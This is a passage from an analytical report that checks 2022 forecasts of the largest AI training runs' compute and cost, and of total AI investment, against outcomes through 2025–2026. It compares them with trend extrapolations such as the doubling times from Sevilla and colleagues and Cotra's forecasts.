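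The reason is probably that a different stage of training began to give the best return. Developers had found that, after a model had learned from text, they could greatly improve its reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers. This second stage takes less compute with a smaller model, because the model has to generate a very large number of attempts. OpenAI could therefore get a better product by using less compute in the first stage and more in the second.

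None of this changes the answers to the forecasting questions, which concern the largest run, not the best model or OpenAI's latest one. GPT-4.5 probably didn't set the record either, since a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 3. OpenAI would have needed about 25 times GPT-4's compute to match Grok 4.

The second stage complicates the definition of a run. For GPT-3, the later training was small enough to ignore. By 2025 it could be a substantial share of the total, and developers often build several products from one first stage. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model in its tally of large models, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It is unclear whether the XPT's "experiment" and Metaculus's "training runs" include the second stage.

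Whether the trend held through 2025 depends on the dates used to measure it. The compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 5.1 a year between the releases of PaLM and Grok 4, and about 4 a year between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4. Measured from August 2022, when OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training stage, to May 2025, when xAI probably finished Grok 4, the growth was 3.2 times a year.

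The growth was also uneven. The record in released models rose about 19-fold during 2023, not at all during 2024 and tenfold during 2025. Rahman and colleagues had written in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above that level, came out about seven weeks into 2025. A flat forecast would therefore have looked much better at the end of 2024 than two months later. Over the whole period, growth of around four times a year fits the record reasonably well, unlike Metaculus's 2.3.

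### Runs in 2026

If the largest run had grown 4.6 times a year after Grok 4's release, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached about 2.3 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. But on Poleg's chart, the most expensive run to date was still near Grok 4's level that month, which suggests that no run with a published estimate was several times larger.

This could mean that growth slowed or that outsiders lost track of it. The hardware for larger runs existed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Microsoft's site in Atlanta had the equivalent of 370,000 H100s in October 2025, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% efficiency. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000, enough for a run of between 1.8 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.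 But companies also use such sites to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so capacity is only an upper limit on what a developer could train in one place.

Forecasters in late 2025 thought a run of that size was likely. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. That was twice the compute of Grok 4, the largest known model when the question was asked. In December 2025, the consensus on the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page was 81% for a US developer and 55% for a developer elsewhere. On Epoch AI's trend, a US developer would reach 10²⁷ FLOP about a year and a half before the deadline. The 19% chance that no US developer would meet the deadline may reflect doubt that the run would happen and doubt that anyone outside the company would find out about it.

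In May 2025 Epoch AI's researchers expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 if trends continued, about 10 if investment stalled once companies had finished the data centres already under construction, and about 80 if investment accelerated. Their first version of the trend scenario implied an unreasonable demand for electricity by 2030, so they reduced the investment in it. The revised scenario still has the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the growth starts from Grok 4. That is around 80 times the median on Metaculus's older question for the end of 2030.

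## How much would be invested in AI

The Metaculus forecasters who underestimated training compute were much closer in predicting how much money would go into AI companies. The public's median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, although its median for 2023 was far too high. Both results depend on which kinds of spending count as investment.

### What the forecasters expected

Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) opened on 12 October 2022, the same day as the question on training compute. The medians in the February 2023 report, in 2021 dollars, were these:

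| Date | Pro Forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $195 billion | $282 billion |
| 2025 | $340 billion | $489 billion |

Like the compute medians, these numbers come from a language model's summary of the report's tables. The report's text describes the reasoning about investment but gives no medians. Metaculus provides some support for the public's figure for 2023. It has displayed a median of $290 billion for this question, with the middle half of the distribution between $240 billion and $343 billion, but the display doesn't give a year.

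The Pros' numbers also fit the reasoning in the report. According to Metaculus, some forecasters expected a pause. They thought economic trouble and the after-effects of the pandemic would hold investment back, and that it would pick up once more businesses used AI and the maturing AI companies needed more money to expand. When the question opened, the latest published total was $176.47 billion, for 2021, according to *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed $300 billion* (2023), a question on another forecasting website, Good Judgment Open. From that level, the Pros' medians imply growth of 5% a year until 2023 and 32% a year from then until 2025. The public's medians imply 26% a year until 2023 and then the same 32%.

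Forecasters disagreed most about the near term. Some pointed to AI's potential to raise productivity, and others to the weak economy and doubts about the technology. Their expectations for investment in 2025 ranged from slower growth to an explosion. They also thought the meaning of "AI company" might shift, because companies had a reason to call themselves that and nearly every company of any size might be using AI by 2052. Several forecasters thought the question would have no clear answer by then.

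### What counts as investment

The figures that answer the question come from Our World in Data, which takes them from Stanford's AI Index. The index gets them from Quid, a company that collects data on business deals. The matching Our World in Data series, *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), uses constant 2021 dollars, as the question does, and includes a yearly total.

That total is the sum of four kinds of deal defined in Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026). Private investment means investments of more than $1.5 million in AI companies. Mergers and acquisitions are deals in which companies combine or one buys another. In a public offering, a company raises money by selling shares or similar securities to the public. A minority stake is less than half of a company's shares. An earlier version, Our World in Data's *Corporate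 investment in artificial intelligence by type*, used the same four categories for the years up to 2022.

Our World in Data's series on AI investment leaves out capital expenditure, which is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It also leaves out companies' internal research, government funding and all publicly traded companies. Our World in Data therefore warns that the series underestimates total spending on AI.

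Five invented transactions show how the three measures differ:

| Transaction | Private investment | Total corporate investment | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A venture fund invests $2 billion in an AI start-up | $2 billion | $2 billion | – |
| A company buys an AI start-up for $3 billion | – | $3 billion | – |
| An AI company raises $1 billion in its first public share sale | – | $1 billion | – |
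| A company buys a fifth of an AI start-up for $0.5 billion | – | $0.5 billion | – |
| A large technology firm builds a $4 billion data centre | – | – | $4 billion |
| Sum | $2 billion | $6.5 billion | $4 billion |

Only some of this money pays for AI development. The $3 billion for the acquired start-up goes to its previous owners, who may spend it on anything. The $2 billion from the venture fund goes to the start-up itself, which can use it to hire people or rent computing.

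Adding capital expenditure to the other totals can count the same computing twice. Suppose the start-up spends its $2 billion renting chips in the technology firm's new data centre. Private investment includes the $2 billion, and the firm's capital expenditure includes the cost of the same chips.

### Revisions and inflation

The AI Index has revised its figures for past years, and has roughly doubled the one for 2021. Its 2022 edition gave $176.47 billion, which is the figure forecasters started from that year. The 2026 edition gives $360 billion, according to a summary by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026).

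The figure for 2023 has changed much less. In late 2025 Metaculus displayed $168.2 billion for that year in a list beside another question, will_aldred and elifland's *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI* (2023). This is probably the official answer, since the year was long over. Adjusted for inflation, $168.2 billion in 2021 dollars is about $189 billion in 2023 dollars. The newer data imply a slightly higher number. Digital Applied gives $253 billion for 2024, and Ridwan (2026), in *Global Corporate Investment Value Trends in AI 2013-2024*, reports that investment grew by 25.54% that year:

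$253 billion ÷ 1.2554 ≈ $202 billion for 2023.

The difference is about 7%. A revision after Metaculus settled the question would explain it. Such a revision wouldn't affect the result, because only the first published figure counts.

For 2025, the first figure is the one that Our World in Data took from the 2026 edition in April of that year. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work and how much money is in AI* gives the edition's total as $581.69 billion in current dollars, of which $344.7 billion was private investment. US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so in 2021 dollars the total is

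$582 billion ÷ 1.19 ≈ $489 billion,

and private investment is about $290 billion. Without this adjustment, the public's median for 2025 would look 16% too low instead of almost exactly right.

Our World in Data adjusts for inflation using consumer prices because no price index exists for the things AI companies buy. The adjusted figures measure what else people could have bought with the money, not how much computing it paid for. The money paid for much more computing than the same sum would have in 2021, because chips became cheaper relative to their speed.

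### The verdict on total investment

For 2023, the Pros' median was 16% too high and the public's was 68% too high. If the $290 billion median and its range are for that year, the outcome was also far below the bottom of the public's middle half. Good Judgment Open's question used a threshold of $300 billion in current dollars. The public's median on Metaculus, equivalent to about $317 billion in 2023 dollars, implied that investment would pass that threshold, but actual investment was only about two-thirds of it.

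Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also somewhat overestimated economic indicators of AI progress, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

For 2025, the Pros' median was 30% too low, while the public's matched the outcome. Both groups expected investment to grow by about 32% a year between 2023 and 2025, but it grew by about 70% a year, from $168 billion to $489 billion. The public's median for 2025 was right only because its 2023 forecast was far too high, which offset its underestimate of growth.

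Timing also helped the public's forecast for 2025. Total investment in 2024 was only about $219 billion in 2021 dollars. If the question had included that year, a forecast halfway between the public's medians for 2023 and 2025 on a logarithmic scale would have been about $370 billion, or 1.7 times the actual figure. The same calculation for the Pros gives about $257 billion, which is 18% too high. *Economy* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that investment then more than doubled in 2025. That increase brought it in line with the public's forecast.

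Knowing about the boom didn't guarantee a better forecast. The Metaculus list that showed $168.2 billion for 2023 also included a forecast of $634 billion for 2025, even though that year was nearly over. This was 30% above the outcome and less accurate than the public's median forecast from early 2023. The list's forecast for 2032 was $1.94 trillion, which investment would reach by growing 22% a year from its 2025 level.

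The Metaculus display with the $290 billion median also shows a "final result" of $435 billion, which doesn't fit this account. The display again gives no year, but the figure can't be for 2023 if the answer for that year was $168.2 billion. If Metaculus used $435 billion as the answer for 2025, the public's median was 12% too high and the Pros' was 22% too low, so both forecasts would be fairly good.

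A more serious doubt is that much of the growth the public seemed to predict came from a change in the data, which doubled the 2021 figure. By the first published numbers, investment rose from $176 billion in 2021 to $489 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.8. By the current numbers, it rose from $360 billion to $489 billion, a factor of only 1.4, after falling by about half between 2021 and 2023.

If the AI Index had counted deals in 2025 as narrowly as it first counted those in 2021, its total would have been about half as large, or $240 billion, and both medians would have been too high, the Pros' by a factor of 1.4 and the public's by a factor of 2. This is an extreme case, since the much smaller revision for 2023 suggests that the index had already broadened its count by then. Even so, the public predicted the number that Our World in Data would publish more accurately than how fast investment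 would grow.

### Capital expenditure and the other measures

The largest technology firms pay for much of their AI work themselves, without investment deals. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, an increase of 77%. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July 2026, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. If they keep to these plans, the two companies will together spend slightly more in 2026 than all four did in 2025.

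Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies run data centres for ordinary services. The $410 billion is therefore an upper limit on the four companies' capital expenditure on AI in 2025, but it excludes other companies, such as xAI and Oracle.

The table compares the forecasts for 2025 with each measure. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too high.

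| Measure for 2025 | Outcome in 2021 dollars | Pros' median ÷ outcome | Public's median ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | $290 billion | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Capital expenditure of the four firms | $345 billion | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Total corporate investment | $489 billion | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total corporate investment plus capital expenditure | $834 billion | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Total corporate investment is the right measure for scoring the forecasts because it matches the question's wording and source. The Pros' forecast was close to the four firms' capital expenditure only by coincidence, since they were predicting investment in AI companies and the series excludes these firms.

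The last row is the closest to a broad measure of "money going into AI", and both forecasts were too low by that measure. This measure exaggerates the error because it counts some computing twice and includes spending unrelated to AI. But it also leaves out internal research budgets and government money, which would raise the figure. A reader in 2022 who used the public's forecast of $489 billion to estimate the whole industry's spending would probably have expected too little, even though the forecast itself was correct.

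### The XPT's indirect measures

The XPT covered investment with two questions about the US economy, one on spending on computer research and development and one on the percentage of GDP that comes from software and information services. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute listed both among the questions that resolve in 2030, but did not give the forecasts.

Participants predicted research spending and GDP shares for 2030, so neither forecast can be scored earlier. Unlike the running maximum in Question 46, both values can fall, so a high value in 2026 would not prove a low forecast for 2030 wrong.

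Both measures are also only loosely related to AI investment. Computer research includes a lot of work on other subjects, and companies normally record chips bought to serve customers as capital expenditure, not research.

The GDP share measures what an industry produces, minus what it buys from other industries. When an American company buys chips made in Taiwan, the purchase adds to both US investment and imports, so it doesn't directly raise GDP. The share rises only if software and information services grow faster than the rest of the economy, and even a boom raises it slowly. If the industry began with 10% of GDP and grew by 10% a year while everything else grew by 2%, its share after five years would be about 14%. By comparison, the cost of the largest training run rose more than tenfold in less than a year, between PaLM and GPT-4. A participant could therefore forecast the GDP share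 accurately without knowing how large training runs would become.

### Why the total was easier to predict than the largest run

The cost of the largest training run depends on both total investment and how much one developer commits to one model, and these can move in opposite directions. By current figures, total investment in 2021 dollars fell from $360 billion in 2021 to about $180 billion in 2023. During those years, OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at many times the cost of any earlier model. Google could do so regardless of total investment, because the total doesn't include Google's own spending.

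Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million to train, about 0.09% of total corporate investment in AI in 2025. The superforecasters' median forecasts of training cost in 2022 were $35 million for 2024 and roughly $100 million for 2030, which gives about $42 million for 2025 by interpolation. That is 0.012% of the Pros' forecast of total investment and 0.009% of the public's, so the actual share was seven to ten times as large as the forecasts imply. No participant forecast this share, and the figures combine two tournaments with different forecasters, but those differences can't explain so wide a gap.

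Whether any company can pay for a very large training run depends on how investment is distributed as well as on the total. A run like Grok 4's, for example, requires roughly $6 billion of hardware. If 5,000 companies divided $250 billion equally, each would get $50 million, and none could pay for such a run. If one company received a tenth of the same total, it would have $25 billion, enough to buy the hardware four times over. A forecaster who predicted the total perfectly still wouldn't know which case was closer to the truth.

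The record for 2025 looks more like the second case. Stanford HAI describes investment as heavily concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals, and its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts private investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, or 83% of the world total, compared with $12.4 billion in China. The split between countries is only indirect evidence, because thousands of American start-ups could have shared the money. Stronger evidence comes from the capital expenditure of the four large technology firms, which averaged just over $100 billion each. $6 billion of hardware is about 6% of that, so any of them could have paid for a record run without changing its budget much.

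Concentration also makes the total harder to predict. Our World in Data notes that a single large deal can cause a spike in one year. If an acquisition worth tens of billions of dollars closes in January instead of December, it moves from one year's total to the next. The match between the public's forecast and the 2025 total is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it would be if the total were made up of thousands of small investments.

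A more accurate forecast of total AI investment would hardly have improved forecasts of what the largest training run would cost. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 had expected total investment of $340 billion and a largest run costing $42 million in 2025, and then learned that the total would be $489 billion. Raising the forecast cost of the run in proportion would have given about $60 million, about an eighth of what xAI probably spent on Grok 4.

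## What extrapolating the trend would have predicted

A forecaster in October 2022 could have assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing at its past rate, without considering company budgets, data shortages or total investment. Her accuracy would have depended on which rate she chose, because published estimates of the doubling time ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years.

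### Two doubling times from one paper

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) produced the most thorough estimates then available in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to February 2022, most of them widely cited, historically important or clear advances on earlier work, and estimated the compute used in each system's final training run. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time and calculated doubling times from the slopes.

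Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Compute for these large models doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

The data ended two months before Google published PaLM, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was a natural starting point for anyone forecasting in October. From April 2022 to the end of 2024 is about 33 months, so the two rates give

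6-month doubling: 2.5 × 10²⁴ × 2^(33 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

10-month doubling: 2.5 × 10²⁴ × 2^(33 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest known model released by then, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The faster trend's prediction was therefore too high by a factor of 2.3 and the slower trend's too low by a factor of about 2, so the two errors were similar in size. If Grok 3 counts, both predictions were too low, the faster trend's by a factor of 4 and the slower trend's by a factor of 19.

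The two trends are easier to tell apart a year later, at the end of 2025. Extrapolating the faster one gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, while the slower one gives 5.7 × 10²⁵, about a ninth of that estimate.

The slower trend is also very close to the forecasters' predictions. The Metaculus forecasters expected a doubling about every ten months. The superforecasters' medians for spending and chip prices imply 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, the same as the ten-month trend. Extrapolation would have improved on these forecasts only if the forecaster had chosen the faster rate.

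A careful reader of the paper had good reason to choose the slower, ten-month figure. The tournaments asked about the largest models, and Sevilla and colleagues favoured treating large models as a separate trend, whereas the six-month figure described notable models in general. But the abstract gives only the six-month figure, and someone who had read nothing else could easily have made the better forecast for 2025.

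### How firm the slower trend was

The ten-month doubling time was estimated from only 16 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. Doubling every 7.7 months gives a forecast of 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, almost exactly Gemini Ultra's compute, while doubling every 17.1 months gives 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise.

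They also offered four possible causes of the slowdown, in case it was real. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 had raised prices and delayed deliveries. Engineers had found it hard to split very large models across many chips. Budgets might have been reaching their limits, and companies might have trained large models without publishing them. A forecaster who blamed the chip shortage should have expected growth to pick up once it ended, and one who suspected unpublished models should have doubted that growth had slowed at all. Only a limit on budgets gave a strong reason to expect slow growth to last.

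At the start of 2022, the fitted line for large models was at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, 40 times higher than the line for smaller models. If training compute kept doubling every 5.7 months for the smaller models and every 9.9 months for the large ones, the smaller models would catch up in about six years. A typical notable model can't use more compute than the largest models, so at least one of the two rates had to change by about 2028, and the paper gave no way to tell which.

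Since the forecasting questions asked for a maximum, a forecaster might instead have used only models that set a record when they came out. Sevilla and colleagues fitted that trend too, but advised against relying on it because a few unusual projects, including DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, could dominate the result. Without those two models, records doubled every 7.5 months. Including them lengthens the doubling time to 8.5 months according to the paper's table, or a year according to its text. The 7.5-month trend gives 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, the closest match of any of these trends, but its figure for 2025 is only a third of the actual one.

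### OpenAI's trend of 2018

An older and better-known trend overshot. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Sources differ slightly on the doubling time. Hadshar gives 3.6 months, AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes 3.5 months from the original post, and OpenAI's current page gives 3.4 months.

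OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could combine several new ways of spreading a training run across many chips. Companies already owned much larger numbers of chips for running finished models, and could use some of them for training. OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually, but thought that limit was far away, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware.

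Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately. GPT-3 (May 2020) used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues summarise. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 550 over that period. Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 had been more than two years.

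OpenAI had measured past growth fairly well. Sevilla and colleagues had about twice as many models for nearly the same period, from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaZero, and fitting a single trend gave them a doubling time of 3.7 months. But it would have been a mistake to assume that the same growth could continue, because much of it came from moving from a few chips to many, which developers could do cheaply only once. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results in OpenAI's data used one to eight GPUs, and a few years later the largest used hundreds or more. Going from eight chips to eighty costs little compared with a technology company's budget, but several more tenfold increases would raise the cost to billions of dollars.

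Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and examined what would happen if it continued. His post on the AI Impacts website was probably the "AI Impacts note" from which Team 341 in the XPT took its argument that the trend could last only a few more years. The team was right about that trend, in which compute grew tenfold a year. But some people in 2022 said much the same about the trend of compute doubling every six months. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called it "probably unsustainable" in a summary of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues. Compute kept growing at about that rate until at least mid-2025.

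The table starts every trend from PaLM. The row for language models uses the paper's separate doubling time for language systems, 4.8 months. Forecasters could reasonably have chosen that rate too, since PaLM is a language model.

| Trend | Doubling time | End of 2024 (FLOP) | End of 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov, largest runs, 2018–2020 | 24 months or more | up to 6.5 × 10²⁴ | up to 9.2 × 10²⁴ |
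| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 10 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, records without the two AlphaGo versions | 7.5 months | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models since 2010 | 6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, language models | 4.8 months | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
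| Largest known released model | – | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The highest forecast for the end of 2024 is more than 300 times the lowest. All the trends came from work already published by October 2022.

### Turning the trend into dollars

Question 46 was about money, and the published costs gave no usable trend. Sevilla and colleagues listed outside estimates that fell steeply, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II) in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

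The estimates also conflicted with others from the time. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the hardware for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million to buy, which is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero's training run costing $35 million. Cotra's figures imply that a run the size of AlphaStar's cost about $1 million, a twelfth of the paper's estimate. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate were right, the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024 would have meant that the record training cost did not grow for seven years.

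It was safer to extrapolate compute and then convert it into dollars. The XPT teams put PaLM's cost at about $10 million. If computing per dollar improves by a quarter each year, it improves 1.9-fold over 33 months. Compute grows 45-fold over the same period on the six-month trend and about 10-fold on the ten-month trend, so the largest run at the end of 2024 would cost

6-month doubling: $10 million × 45 ÷ 1.9 ≈ $240 million

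10-month doubling: $10 million × 10 ÷ 1.9 ≈ $52 million.

These figures start from a rental price, so the right comparison is Gemini Ultra's rental cost of $192 million. The faster trend's prediction was a quarter too high, and the slower trend's was too low by a factor of 3.7. Both were closer than the superforecasters' median, which was too low by a factor of 5.5. The experts' median of $60 million was slightly closer than the slower trend's prediction.

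### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020, Cotra had used a trend in spending to make a much higher forecast, that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar quotes her as saying that this would require spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies like Google. She guessed that the most expensive unreleased run in 2020 had cost between $2 million and $8 million. If spending doubled every six months from there, it would reach $1 billion in three and a half to four and a half years.

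Cotra became less confident after the market downturn of 2022, but the change was small compared with the factor of almost 30 between her forecast and the tournament's. Hadshar also mentions a conservative version of Cotra's forecast, at $300 million.

To judge which forecast was nearer as a ratio, we need the point halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of their product:

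√($35 million × $1 billion) ≈ $187 million.

If the largest run cost more than that, Cotra was nearer. If it cost less, the superforecasters were.

| Largest run and measure | Cost | $35 million was too low by a factor of | $1 billion was too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, amortised | $50 million | 1.4 | 20 |
| End of 2024, cloud rental | $192 million | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| End of 2024 if Grok 3 counts, amortised | about $300 million | 9 | 3.3 |
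| End of 2025, amortised | $500 million | 14 | 2 |

By rental cost, Cotra's and the superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2024 were equally accurate. Cotra's forecast was in 2020 dollars, and adjusting it for inflation would raise it by about 18% and make the superforecasters very slightly more accurate. By amortised cost, the superforecasters were much more accurate, unless Grok 3 is counted.

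The last row is a little unfair to the superforecasters because their $35 million forecast was for 2024, but the $42 million that their medians imply for 2025 is still 12 times too low. Measured by rental cost, training Grok 4 probably cost between $1 billion and $1.8 billion, so Cotra's forecast was about right or somewhat too low. It is unclear whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of the year. Her forecast was probably too high if it meant the start, but much better than the tournament's on either measure if it meant the end.

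Cotra also made her forecast two years before the XPT's participants made theirs. Hadshar found it striking that the XPT's forecasts had already proved inaccurate by 2023, even though they were more recent than Cotra's and were for an earlier date. The conservative figure of $300 million would have been more accurate still, at 1.6 times too high for the end of 2024 by rental cost and 1.7 times too low for the end of 2025 by amortised cost.

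### Spending growth and the date of transformative AI

Small differences in an assumed growth rate compound over decades. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, is similar to Cotra's but estimates the necessary training compute from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's compute and its performance. Cotra had instead used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress with the XPT's forecasts and reran the model.

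| Source | Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 6.4% to 11% | 11 to 7 years |
| All experts, 2024–2050 | 5.7% to 19.5% | 12 to 4 years |
| Cotra, from 2025 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach model | 34% to 91% | 2.4 to 1.1 years |
| Amortised cost, from GPT-4 to Grok 4 | about 150% to 200% | 9 to 8 months |

The last row depends on whether we count from the ends of the two training runs or from the release dates. Either way, the measured growth is well above every assumption in the table, including Epoch AI's. The model's starting cost of $60 million in 2023 would have reached only $220 million in 2025 even at 91% growth a year, less than half of Grok 4's estimated cost. But the assumed rates were all for the long run, so two years of faster growth don't show they were wrong.

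The XPT's lower rates moved the model's results by decades:

| Result of the Direct Approach model | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth was the largest cause of the difference, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. By a rough calculation, the largest training run would cost about $27 billion by 2036 if spending grew 60% a year, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range. It would cost about $94 million, almost 300 times less, if spending grew at the superforecasters' median rate of 8.6%.

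Cotra's model changed in the same way when Hadshar used the superforecasters' medians as inputs. The probability of having enough compute for transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Among the inputs that the XPT had covered, spending growth was again the largest cause of the change.

The XPT's participants did not forecast these dates themselves. Hadshar and the Institute stress that the calculation takes the rest of the model for granted, and that participants would probably have rejected parts of it. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the model's 53%. The experts gave 16%, compared with 65%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% above its previous peak, and participants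 may have doubted that any amount of compute would cause such growth.

The inputs don't match exactly either. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% confidence intervals, while the XPT's come from the median 5th- and 95th-percentile forecasts. Epoch AI could also use research published after the tournament closed. Its default inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent its staff's overall views. The model's results vary from run to run, so Hadshar and the Institute averaged five runs for each set of inputs. In three of roughly 50 runs, the median date was after 2100. They discarded those runs after Epoch AI's staff agreed that the cause was probably a software fault.

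These uncertainties could move a date by some years, but they hardly affect the comparison between the three sets of inputs. People using this kind of model in 2022 to plan for transformative AI would have reached very different conclusions depending on whose spending forecast they trusted.

### How simple rules performed across the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested extrapolation more broadly in its review of the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

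The result for medians is more relevant here because the $35 million and $60 million forecasts for training cost were also group medians. Participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, but their arguments about budgets and data didn't make them more accurate than a rule that ignored those arguments.

The mix of questions helps explain this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both rules do well on such questions. Participants also expected too much change in some fields. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

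For training compute, a no-change forecast from PaLM would have given 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the end of 2024, which was 20 times too low, while extending the six-month trend would have given a figure 2.3 times too high. Both rules beat individual participants across the 38 questions, but here their forecasts differ by a factor of 45. Their average performance is therefore little help in choosing between them for a particular question, and no help in choosing which trend to extend.

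Extending the wrong series can cause large errors even when growth is steady. Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on the AlexNet measurements, then lowered the rate to about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post looking back at her model, uses Epoch AI's figures to put the actual rate at about 200%. It finds that her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. The post attributes the error on algorithmic progress to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy by then and left little room for improvement, while methods for the most advanced models were improving much faster.

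Changing that one input greatly changed the result. In Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it, "effective compute", meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold growth, with compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox put these figures into Davidson's version and got a median date of 2030, instead of 2043, for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do. Part of that change depends on companies' plans for the next few years, which they may not carry out.

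Exponential trends also become less reliable the further they extend. The six-month and ten-month trends differ by a factor of less than 5 at the end of 2024, but by a factor of 128 at the end of 2030. By 2050, the six-month trend implies a training run costing tens of millions of times the world's yearly economic output, even if chips keep improving by a quarter each year.

Growth must slow well before 2050, as the superforecasters expected. Cotra assumed that spending on one run could never exceed about 1% of the largest country's GDP, or roughly $250 billion for the United States in 2022. Starting from PaLM's $10 million, spending would reach that limit around the beginning of 2031 on the six-month trend and around 2039 on the ten-month trend.

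## Were inputs forecast better or worse than benchmark results?

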